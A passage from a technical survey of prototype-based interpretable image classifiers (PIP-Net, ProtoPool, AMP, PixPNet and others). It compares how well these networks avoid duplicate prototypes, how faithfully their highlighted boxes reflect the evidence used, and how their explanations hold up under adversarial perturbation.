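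PIP-Net still adds up prototype scores, but uses fewer of them. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed it to fix another fault in earlier networks, which pull images of one class toward the same prototypes even if the images have little in common. They give the example of drawings in which two children are happy whenever there is a sun or a dog. A network trained only on the labels "happy" and "sad" could learn one prototype that matches both suns and dogs.

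In PIP-Net, each number in a latent patch stands for one prototype. A softmax makes the numbers in a patch sum to one, and training pushes each patch toward a single prototype. The network first trains without class labels on pairs of altered copies of each photograph, and learns to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both copies. It could do this by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so a second term in the objective rewards using every prototype somewhere in each batch.

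PIP-Net scores each class by taking each prototype's highest value in the image, multiplying it by a weight that cannot be negative, and adding up the results. Training drives more than 99% of the weights to zero. With a ConvNeXt backbone, a bird prediction involves about ten prototypes, four of them for the predicted species. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that the prototypes with nonzero weights for a class give its exact score, so a short list of them can be a complete explanation.

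PIP-Net can also abstain. If an image contains no known part, every class scores near zero, and the network does not convert these scores into probabilities with a final softmax at test time. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cats and dogs. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs, the network accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

PIP-Net records whether a part is present but not how many times it appears, so it cannot separate classes that differ only in that count. Its prototypes are also outputs of the network rather than stored patches, so people are shown training patches that strongly activate each prototype. Chen and colleagues had criticized attention models for this kind of looking up examples afterward.

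A short explanation can still be unclear or irrelevant. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that don't represent a clear concept. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes a run on mammograms in which only 16 of PIP-Net's 48 prototypes were relevant to the abnormalities, and 10 of those were unique.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

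ProtoPNet needs a separate black-head prototype for every black-headed species. ProtoPShare removes some of this repetition after training. According to slides by Zielinski (2023), one of its developers, it repeatedly merges the two most similar prototypes. It counts two prototypes as similar if they activate alike on the training images, even if their vectors are far apart.

ProtoPool learns which prototypes classes share during training. Each class has a few slots, and the network chooses a prototype for each slot from a common pool. Gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so each slot starts with a weighted mixture of prototypes, which Gumbel-Softmax gradually turns into a single choice. Another term in the training objective discourages a class from filling two slots with the same prototype. ProtoPool also scores a prototype by how far its best match exceeds its average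 match over the image, so a prototype that matches all parts of the image equally well scores low.

Nauta and colleagues compared these networks on birds by explanation size and by purity. To measure purity, they took the ten image patches that best matched each prototype and checked how often they contained the same annotated body part:

| Network | Prototypes in total | Used in one prediction | Purity on test images |
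|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet) | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

Among the four older networks, the two with the fewest prototypes have the lowest purity. This fits the example of the sun and the dog, because a network with few prototypes can benefit from using the same one for several purposes. PIP-Net doesn't follow this pattern, but its backbone explains part of its higher purity, which drops from 0.93 to 0.65 when ResNet replaces ConvNeXt.

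Sharing prototypes also produces odd comparisons. In an example from *This Looks Like Those*, ProtoPool supports its correct prediction of a brown thrasher by matching the bird's head to the blue head of a barn swallow. The two heads may share a shape or a contrast, but a single picture of another species does little to help the reader see what they have in common.

### What a prototype consists of

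ProtoPNet's single-patch prototypes cannot represent how parts of an object are arranged, such as a bird's head and wing, whose relative positions differ between perching and flying. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another from image to image, so the reader has to interpret several boxes for each prototype. It compares vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths.

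A prototype shown as a single picture can be ambiguous. If it shows a red throat, the network might be responding to the color, the shape or the contrast. ProtoConcepts, the method of *This Looks Like Those*, addresses this by turning the prototype into a ball in the latent space and showing several of the training patches inside it. In one example, ProtoPNet's single patch for the male ruby-throated hummingbird suggested that the red throat mattered. The patches from ProtoConcepts had throats of different colors, but all showed a gray head above a white breast.

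Every patch inside a prototype's ball gets the same similarity score, so any of them represents the prototype equally well, and ProtoConcepts needs no projection. To make sure that the balls contain patches, training uses a changed cluster cost that pulls the nearest $k$ prototypes toward each image instead of only one, with $k$ up to 10. It also adds a penalty on large radii.

The result depends on the starting radius. With ProtoPool as the base network and a radius of 4.0, only about 61 of 202 balls contained any training patches, and the researchers had to discard the rest. About 188 balls contained patches at a radius of 4.5, and all 202 did at 5.0. But if the balls are too large, the patches inside them have little in common.

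### Transformer backbones

The networks described so far use convolutional backbones. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. These patch vectors can replace ProtoPNet's latent patches, but changing only the backbone works badly. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, as ProtoPNet's backbone. In their two examples, most of the strongest matches were scattered over the background rather than on the bird.

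ProtoPFormer was an early response to this problem. It adds global prototypes, which represent the whole object and steer the local prototypes toward the foreground. ProtoViT combines a transformer with Deformable ProtoPNet's idea, so each prototype consists of several patch-sized pieces that can match different places in the image. However, a transformer's patch vector can contain information from anywhere in the image, so a box around the patch may be misleading.

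### Why several prototypes settle on one part

*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of ten prototypes lie on nearly identical wing patterns. ProtoPNet's training objective helps explain this, because it has no penalty for repetition. If the wing separates a species well from the others, a wing prototype adds points to the correct logit, and a second one adds nearly the same points again. The cluster cost requires only one of the ten prototypes to be close to each image, and the separation cost discourages prototypes of features shared with other species, such as a plain belly. A distinctive wing can therefore attract several prototypes while the belly gets none.

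Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace the problem to neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed late in the training of classifiers. The feature vectors of each class shrink toward a single average, because differences within a class do not help to separate it from other classes. Jia and colleagues argue that a species' latent patches converge in this way to one vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$, and that all its prototypes follow:

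$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbf{p}_{c,k}^{(t)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_c \quad \text{for every } k$$

The argument is more plausible if it means that classification training tends to make the vectors for a species' patches more alike, not identical. If they were identical, the network could not distinguish the head from the wing with any choice of prototypes.

Zhu and colleagues measured the overlap directly. For each test image, they drew a fixed-size box around the best match of every prototype of the correct species. For each pair of boxes, they divided the shared area by the total area the two boxes cover, then averaged the results. The Distinctiveness Score is one minus this average, so 100% means no overlap. The table shows the scores on birds with a DINOv2 backbone and boxes a quarter as wide as the image. TesNet is an earlier network whose training penalties push a species' prototypes toward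 right angles to one another.

| Network | 3 prototypes per species | 5 prototypes per species |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 5.8% | 12.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| TesNet | 41.2% | 81.9% |
| ProtoPool | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 86.4% | 94.5% |

A score of 12% means the boxes overlap by 88% on average. Two boxes 56 pixels wide overlap that much when they are offset by less than four pixels. Deformable ProtoPNet's flexible pieces did not help with this part of the problem, which ProtoPool had largely solved by 2022.

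The original design is probably less flawed than the ProtoPNet figure suggests, because ProtoPNet does badly on this backbone in other ways. Only 1.3% of its prototypes consistently marked the same body part across photographs, compared with the 56% that Jia and colleagues report for ProtoPNet on the same dataset with a convolutional backbone.

### Clustering patches instead of training prototypes

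Zhu and colleagues no longer let gradient descent move the prototypes. They call their prototypes non-parametric because each one is a running average of patch vectors. In the first stage the DINOv2 backbone stays fixed, and a separate step discards background patches. An algorithm then divides the remaining patches of each species among its prototypes. If $S$ is the table of similarities between patches and prototypes, and $A$ contains a one wherever a patch belongs to a prototype and a zero elsewhere, the algorithm looks for

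$$\max_A \operatorname{Tr}(A^\top S)$$

which is the largest total similarity between patches and their assigned prototypes. Each patch must belong to one prototype, and all prototypes of a species must receive about the same number of patches. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds an approximate solution by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn. Each prototype then moves a small step toward the average of its patches.

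With 1,000 bird patches and five prototypes, each prototype gets about 200 patches, so the five cannot all represent the same small area of the wing. But a bill covers far fewer patches than a wing, so this equal division may force the algorithm to split the wing between two prototypes or group the bill with the rest of the head.

In the second stage, the prototypes stay fixed and training adapts the backbone to the bird images. Zhu and colleagues insert a new transformer block that initially passes every vector through unchanged, and train only this block and the prototypes' weights. A contrastive term in the objective pulls each patch toward its own prototype and away from the other prototypes of its species.

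They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The first stage alone gave a Distinctiveness of 96.1%. Adapting the backbone without the contrastive term lowered it to 80.4%, while adapting it with the term gave 96.7% (slightly higher than the run in the table). The prototypes did not move in the second stage, so the extra overlap must have come from changes in the patch vectors. This is good evidence for the tendency that Jia and colleagues describe.

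Another of these tests shows that prototypes can score well on Distinctiveness by highlighting different pieces of background. Without the step that discards background, the method still scored 92.7%, although only 28% of its prototypes marked the same part consistently, compared with 66% in the full method. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a Comprehensiveness Score, which compares the combined area the prototypes highlight with the bird's outline. At the most lenient threshold, their method scores 73.6%, TesNet 43.2% and ProtoPNet 7.5%. They give no Comprehensiveness Score for ProtoPool, the closest rival on Distinctiveness, but their pictures show some of its prototypes on the background.

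### Prototypes at right angles

Jia and colleagues argue that penalties like TesNet's are too weak, because the classification objective can outweigh them. Their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes right angles compulsory. The prototypes of species $c$ form the columns of a matrix $U_c$ that must satisfy

$$U_c^\top U_c = I$$

so each column has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Mathematicians call the set of all such matrices the Stiefel manifold. After every training step, a correction returns the matrix to this set, so two prototypes can never become the same vector.

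AMP squares the projection of each patch $\mathbf{f}$ onto each prototype $\mathbf{u}_{c,k}$, keeps the highest value in the image, and adds these values with weights $\sigma_{c,k}$:

$$L_c = \sum_{k} \sigma_{c,k}\, \max_{\mathbf{f}}\, (\mathbf{u}_{c,k}^\top \mathbf{f})^2$$

Training subtracts a small constant from each weight at every step and sets any negative result to zero, which switches off prototypes that contribute little. Each species starts with ten prototypes, and most bird images activate three after training.

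Two perpendicular prototype vectors can still match the same place in a photograph. For example, a patch of wing with the vector $(\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2)/\sqrt{2}$ scores 0.5 on both prototypes and can be the best match for both. Jia and colleagues recognize this problem and add two penalties, one on activation maps that spread over the image and one on maps that overlap. So AMP also depends on the kind of penalties they criticize, although its prototypes cannot collapse to a single vector.

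The AMP paper reports no measure of overlap. On birds, the share of prototypes that consistently mark the same part fell from 76.8% to 65.0% without the right-angle constraint and to 74.6% without the overlap penalty. Fifty people also rated AMP's parts as more diverse than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet. These results suggest that the constraint helps, but they don't measure how many duplicates remain.

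AMP's prototypes are directions in the latent space and, unlike ProtoPNet's, do not exactly match any training patch. After training, the method illustrates each prototype with the training patch that activates it most strongly, much as PIP-Net does.

### One attention head per prototype

Lin and Wright's method, Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL), adds an attention layer between a convolutional backbone and the prototypes. The layer has ten parallel parts, called heads. Each head recomputes the vector of every grid cell as a mixture of information from all cells, using its own learned weights. Every species has ten prototypes, one for each head, and the network compares each prototype only with the output of its head. If the heads specialize in different features, the prototypes will differ too.

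This architecture does not force the heads to specialize. In their appendix, Lin and Wright acknowledge that prototypes on different heads may still converge if one feature, such as the wing, is especially useful. They therefore add a contrastive penalty that makes each head match its own prototypes more closely than those of other heads. Another penalty discourages matches outside the bird, and it requires training images with masks that mark the bird's pixels.

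Their Diversity score combines two faults:

$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Redundancy} + \text{Imbalance}}{2}$$

Redundancy is the average overlap between prototypes that match the same body part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of the number of prototypes on each part. With 15 body parts, ten prototypes on ten different parts have a redundancy of 0 and an imbalance of 0.33, which gives a Diversity of 0.83. Ten identical prototypes on one part have a Diversity of about 0.03, if the redundancy average excludes parts with no prototypes. A second score, Coverage, is high if most prototypes match some body part and most body parts have a prototype.

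| Network | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with masks | 0.596 | 0.427 |

The heads and the contrastive penalty together raise Diversity by 0.125 over ProtoPNet. The masks, which show where the bird is, add another 0.150, more than half of the total improvement. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* introduced PixPNet to limit how much of the image each patch can depend on. PixPNet has the highest Diversity but the lowest Coverage.

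On a dataset of manipulated faces, the gain is smaller and less certain. ProtoPNet's Diversity is 0.312, and DAPL's without masks is 0.378. For DAPL with masks, Lin and Wright report 0.318 in their table but 0.442 in their text.

Lin and Wright did not test ProtoPool or the clustering method, which scored best on Zhu and colleagues' measure. The two studies also use different backbones and define diversity differently, so their results cannot show which remedy works best. The evidence for reduced overlap is clearest for clustering, because Zhu and colleagues measured overlap directly and tested the parts of their method separately.

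### Attaching names to prototypes

Even a distinct prototype has no name, so the reader has to guess what it stands for. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) groups part prototypes into clusters that represent concepts, without using extra labels. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to connect prototypes to concepts that people named in advance.

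Colamonaco and colleagues start from the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then predicts the class from these alone. A user of such a model cannot see what it has learned to treat as blond hair, which might be a feature of the background. Colamonaco and colleagues insert prototypes between the image and the concepts. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, and the model compares each part with its prototypes. A table lists every prototype with a picture and its concepts. The model assigns each image part the concepts of the prototypes that the part resembles.

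The pictures come from a decoder, as in Li and colleagues' digit network. To keep the pictures realistic, Colamonaco and colleagues replace each prototype with the closest part of a real image halfway through training. They also turn each picture back into a vector and use that vector in the calculation, so the prototype cannot contain information that is missing from its picture.

People can correct the table by hand. In one experiment, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on pairs of colored digits with some wrong concept labels, so some prototypes showed one digit but had the label of another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

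The method needs a label for every concept in the training images, which a vision-language model could supply, and a way to divide images into parts. For the bird dataset, Colamonaco and colleagues treated each photograph as a single part. The bird prototypes therefore have named concepts but show whole images, so they cannot show which part of the bird, such as the head or wing, supports a particular name.

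## Whether the highlighted region is the evidence the network used

ProtoPNet draws the two boxes in its explanations in a separate step that has no effect on the prediction. This step upsamples the activation map (enlarges it to the size of the photograph). Readers naturally assume that the boxes enclose what the network compared, but this is true only if each grid cell depends mainly on the pixels directly beneath it.

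### How many pixels affect one cell

The receptive field of a cell is the set of all pixels that can affect its value. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, the field is 3 pixels wide, and after two layers it is 5 pixels wide. It grows much faster once the layers begin to shrink the grid. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time, the width of the field after $L$ layers is

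$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Near the end of a ResNet, neighboring cells are 32 pixels apart, so each further 3 by 3 filter adds 64 pixels to the width of a cell's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) published a method for calculating these fields in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, and their code library, *receptive field*, lists widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. ProtoPNet's input photographs are only 224 pixels wide, so with ResNet-50 even a corner cell's field covers the whole picture. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the same is true of most backbones in earlier prototype networks, and the smallest average field, VGG19's, covers about 70% of the image.

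Suppose that a head prototype has its best match in the upper-right cell of a sparrow photograph. The box then appears over the head, whatever else affected that cell:

```
head pixels (upper right) --+
                            +--> vector of the upper-right cell --> score
wing pixels (lower left)  --+                 |

+--> box at the upper right
```

If the wing pixels affect the vector strongly, a change to the wing can lower the "head" score without altering anything inside the box.

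A cell's position in the latent grid doesn't have to correspond to a position in the photograph. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* describes a network that swaps the grid's rows and columns. Because ProtoPNet ignores the position of the best match, every prediction would stay the same, but the boxes would move to the wrong places. *Keep the Faith* (2023) uses a network with two convolutional layers to prove that an upsampled map cannot, in general, show which pixels mattered.

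These arguments show what can go wrong, but real backbones may behave better. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that influence within a receptive field follows a bell curve and the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the field. A box could therefore roughly mark the influential pixels even when the full field covers the photograph, but researchers have to measure this for each network.

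### Changing pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether pixels outside the box can change the score. For each bird test image, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew its box around the top 10% of values in the enlarged map. An algorithm then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

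They then compared the boxes before and after the changes. The "box shift" in the table is one minus the ratio of the two boxes' shared area to the total area they cover. All four networks had a ResNet-34 backbone, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Network | Box shift | Drop in score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
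| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

For ProtoPNet, a 23.7% drop would lower the clay-colored sparrow's head score from 3.954 to about 3.0. The squared distance between patch and prototype would rise from 0.019 to about 0.05, even though no pixel in the box changed. On average, about 13 more prototypes of other species ranked above the affected prototype. With a VGG16 backbone, the score dropped by only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. On car photographs, with ResNet-34, the score dropped by 28.4%.

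This is a worst-case test, because the algorithm searches for the most damaging changes. The drop proves that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed to the score in the original photograph. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the area outside the box includes the rest of the bird, and other prototypes should depend on it. TesNet's accuracy falls by 5.8 points even though the score under attack hardly changes.

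The score drops are also hard to compare between networks because their scores are on different scales. TesNet projects the patch onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance. Sacha and colleagues think this projection makes TesNet robust, since the drop stayed small when they removed TesNet's special training penalties. TesNet's box also moved least, so the difference in scale probably doesn't fully explain its small score drop.

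### Deleting the marked pixels

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ran the opposite test in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They blacked out the pixels that a drawing method ranked as most important, up to 2% of the image in steps of 0.1%, and measured how much of the similarity score remained at the original cell. They then averaged the results. An average near 1 means that the marked pixels hardly affected the score.

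They compared upsampling with two methods that trace a score back through the backbone. SmoothGrads measures how the score responds to each pixel, averages this over ten noisy copies of the image, and in this version multiplies the result by the pixel's own value. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, designed for ProtoPNet, starts with the similarity score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The table gives the results for patches of test images, with ResNet-50 backbones:

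| Network and images | Upsampling | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, whole bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

ProtoTree's upsampled drawings were barely better than random. ProtoPNet's were much better than random on birds, but Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even an imprecise method is likely to mark some pixels that matter.

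Poorly drawn highlights can also make a network look biased when it isn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird's outline. Upsampling placed 51.9% of ProtoTree's test patches on the background, while PRP placed only 0.5% there. A prototype that appears to show a leaf, like the one that separated the gray catbird from the black tern, may therefore depend on the bird beside it. A ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone still looked biased under PRP, which reduced its share of background patches only from 23.3% to 16.6%.

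The deletion test also gives a rough estimate of how large the important region is. In a longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the image in the order given by PRP. For ProtoPNet prototypes with ResNet-50, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels were deleted. That is about the area of one grid cell, although the network's full receptive field covers the photograph. ProtoTree needed about 7%, as did ProtoPNet with VGG19. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that most of the influence is concentrated in a small region. However, deletion leaves black spots unlike anything in the training photographs, and the spots themselves may cause some of the drop.

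### What better drawings cost

SmoothGrads and PRP need no retraining, because they change only the highlighted region and not the prediction. They need extra computation for every box, however. On a laptop graphics card, Xu-Darme and colleagues found PRP about 1.4 times slower than SmoothGrads with ten noisy copies. The available PRP code works only with ResNet backbones.

A more basic problem is that both methods are post-hoc. If a ProtoPNet explanation relies on one of them to show where the evidence lies, that part of the explanation has the same weakness as a heat map for an opaque network. It needs its own test of faithfulness, and such tests have given conflicting results. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* starts from an image of random pixels, restores the real ones in the order that a drawing method ranks them, and records how quickly the similarity score recovers. PRP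 beat upsampling on a shortened ResNet-18 but did worse on a shortened ResNet-50, where its recovery score was 0.34 and upsampling's was 0.42 (higher is better).

### Training the network to depend on the box

Sacha and colleagues changed how the network is trained rather than how the highlighted region is drawn. In each training step, they picked a prototype of the correct species, hid everything outside its box and ran the image through the network again. They penalized the difference between the activation maps from the two runs so that the network would learn to produce the same map without the hidden pixels. They also covered one to six random rectangles with gray or noise in about half of the training images.

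With both measures, ProtoPNet's score drop fell from 23.7% to 1.7% and its accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 76.5%. The second run through the network made training take about 40% longer. The random rectangles added almost no training time, and on their own they reduced the drop to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%, so they seem to offer the better trade-off. The method did not suit every design, since ProtoPool barely improved and the strongest penalty cut ProtoTree's accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%.

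### Limiting the receptive field

In PixPNet, the network in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, pixels outside a stated region cannot affect a match. PixPNet takes its latent patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller, and an algorithm calculates each cell's exact receptive field from the network's structure. To illustrate a match, PixPNet shows the matching cell's whole receptive field instead of a box around the brightest values. In a heat map, it gives each pixel the highest similarity score of any cell whose receptive field contains it.

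PixPNet also simplifies the decision layer. A species' logit is the unweighted sum of its ten similarity scores, so those ten scores explain it completely. During projection, PixPNet skips duplicates and takes the next most similar patch.

Smaller fields reduce accuracy. These results are for uncropped bird photographs:

| Backbone | Average field, share of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13, cut early | 9.7% | 75.3% |
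| VGG16, cut early | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG16, cut later | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

A field of 9.7% is a square a little under a third as wide as the photograph, which could hold a head or a wing. The version with this field is 6.5 points less accurate than the one with the largest field, although their backbones also differ in other ways. The paper describes PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localizes to object parts, and says it does so without sacrificing accuracy. No single version supports both claims. The most accurate one has a field of 100%, so its guarantee excludes no pixels.

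The guarantee also doesn't identify which pixels inside the field mattered, but the mapping works better than upsampling on the same network. In the test that restores pixels to a random image, the version with the 9.7% field regained its original score after 13.0% of the pixels were restored in PixPNet's order, versus 84.1% in upsampling's order.

### How many matches it takes to fix the prediction

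Even when the boxes are accurate, the few matches an explanation shows may account for only part of the logit, as in the woodpecker example. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how many matches someone would need to know to be certain of the prediction. They define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about the latent patches and prototypes that rules out every other class.

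Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up network that has five prototypes and two classes:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins by 115 to 47. An explanation limited to the best match would show only the royal beak, with a score of 8. A second image could have the same best match but score 6 and 7 on the two emperor features. The emperor penguin would then win by 137 to 115, so the royal beak alone does not determine the class.

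Adding the second-best match is enough to settle the classification. Suppose the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3. The emperor penguin does best if the other emperor feature and the shared feature also score 3 and the royal crests score 0. Even then, the royal penguin wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch is an emperor feature, but its score helps establish the result because no lower-ranked feature can exceed it.

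The general method works in the same way. For a set $\mathcal{E}$ of the highest-scoring prototypes, every other score $a_j$ must satisfy

$$0 \le a_j \le \min_{i \in \mathcal{E}} a_i$$

For each rival class, the method sets every unknown score to whichever of these two extremes helps the rival more. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the set is sufficient. Otherwise the method adds the prototype with the next-highest score and checks again.

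Soria and colleagues also use the geometry of the latent space. If a patch is very close to one prototype, its distance from a second prototype must be about the same as the distance between the two prototypes. They use the triangle inequality to set limits on the unknown distances. An explanation of this kind consists of pairs, each containing a grid cell and a prototype.

With the first method, ProtoPNet needed an average of 239 prototypes to guarantee a prediction on birds, 25 on cars, 78 on cats and dogs, and 288 on flowers. Of the seven datasets, only handwritten digits needed fewer than ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading, because ten matches rarely guarantee the prediction.

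That conclusion depends on a strict standard. The three matches shown for the red-bellied woodpecker guarantee it 16.9 points, and the lowest of them scores 3.890. Given only those matches, another species' ten prototypes could also score 3.890 each, for a total of 38.9 points at weights of 1. Perhaps no photograph would produce such scores, but the method has to allow for them. The sets are therefore large enough to guarantee the prediction, but may be larger than real photographs require. The guarantee also starts from the latent patches, so it doesn't show which pixels produced them.

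Wrong predictions needed larger sets than correct ones, with an average of 352 prototypes compared with 217 on birds, and 141 compared with 12 on cars. This makes sense if wrong predictions tend to have narrow margins over the other classes, since a narrow margin takes more facts to guarantee. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a large set as a warning that the network is uncertain.

In August 2026, *Beyond $L_2$* extended the method to networks with other similarity measures. For networks that compare the angles between vectors, such as TesNet, it applies the triangle inequality to angles. For some newer networks, which represent each prototype as a Gaussian distribution with its own spread, it rescales the distances first. For PIP-Net, it uses the fact that a patch's values have a fixed total, so each known value leaves less for the rest. For ProtoPool, it bounds both a prototype's best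 match and its average match.

Adding prototypes in order of their scores works for all these networks. On birds it gave these averages:

| Network | Prototypes in the sufficient set | Share of all prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 15.7% |
| Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 58 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 2.3% |

The design of the network matters, but the ranking of the networks depends on the images. On flowers, PIP-Net needed 135 prototypes, ProtoPNet 199 and TesNet 295. Computing time limits the geometric methods. On birds, adding prototypes in order took about a second per image for ProtoPNet, while the most precise geometric method took about 40 minutes on average. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, the geometric methods ran out of time.

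The results for PIP-Net also qualify the claim that its explanations are short and complete. The short list of prototypes behind a species' score doesn't show that every other species scored lower. When the method started from those prototypes and added more until it had ruled out the other 199 species, it needed an average of 28.1% of PIP-Net's prototypes.

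## Whether matched parts look alike to people

A box may mark exactly the pixels behind a match and still mislead, because ProtoPNet's similarity scores come from vectors that an opaque backbone computes. The person looking at the two boxes has to guess what the network found similar about them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if this equivalence holds for any two image patches:

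$$\text{similar to the network} \iff \text{similar to a human}$$

They reason that pointing at two heads and calling them alike informs a listener only if the listener finds them alike for the same reasons. If ProtoPNet and a person have different reasons for finding two heads alike, the person would have to make sense of the latent vectors, which nobody can read.

The equivalence fails if the network gives a high score to patches that people find different, or a low score to patches that people can hardly tell apart. Hoffmann and colleagues designed one experiment for each kind of failure.

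### High scores for parts that look different

In the "Head on Stomach" experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues took correctly classified bird photographs and a prototype with a sensible match, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to increase

$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{c \in S'} g_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} g_c$$

where $g_c$ is the prototype's similarity score at grid cell $c$, $S$ contains the cells of the original match, and $S'$ contains the cells where the researchers wanted the match to go. No color value could change by more than 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. The head prototype then matched the stomach, often with a score above 4, which is very high for these networks. The predicted species stayed correct, so nobody checking only the prediction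 would have noticed a problem.

Most of the evidence is selected pictures, but an appendix gives success rates on 200 photographs. For each photograph, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes, and counted a success if at least one match moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This count is lenient because a match could move to any other cell, not only to an absurd one.

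Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered in this way, cut the success rates to 34% and 27%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18, and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

Opaque networks have the same weakness to calculated noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising". Cameras don't produce such noise by accident. The experiment shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that two parts look alike, but it doesn't estimate how often high-scoring parts look different in ordinary photographs.

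A more recent experiment left the test photographs alone and changed the prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained ProtoViT, the transformer-based prototype network, to classify birds. They then replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches they could find in photographs of cars, and refitted the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of bird species that the dataset does not contain. The table gives accuracy on the usual bird test photographs:

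| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

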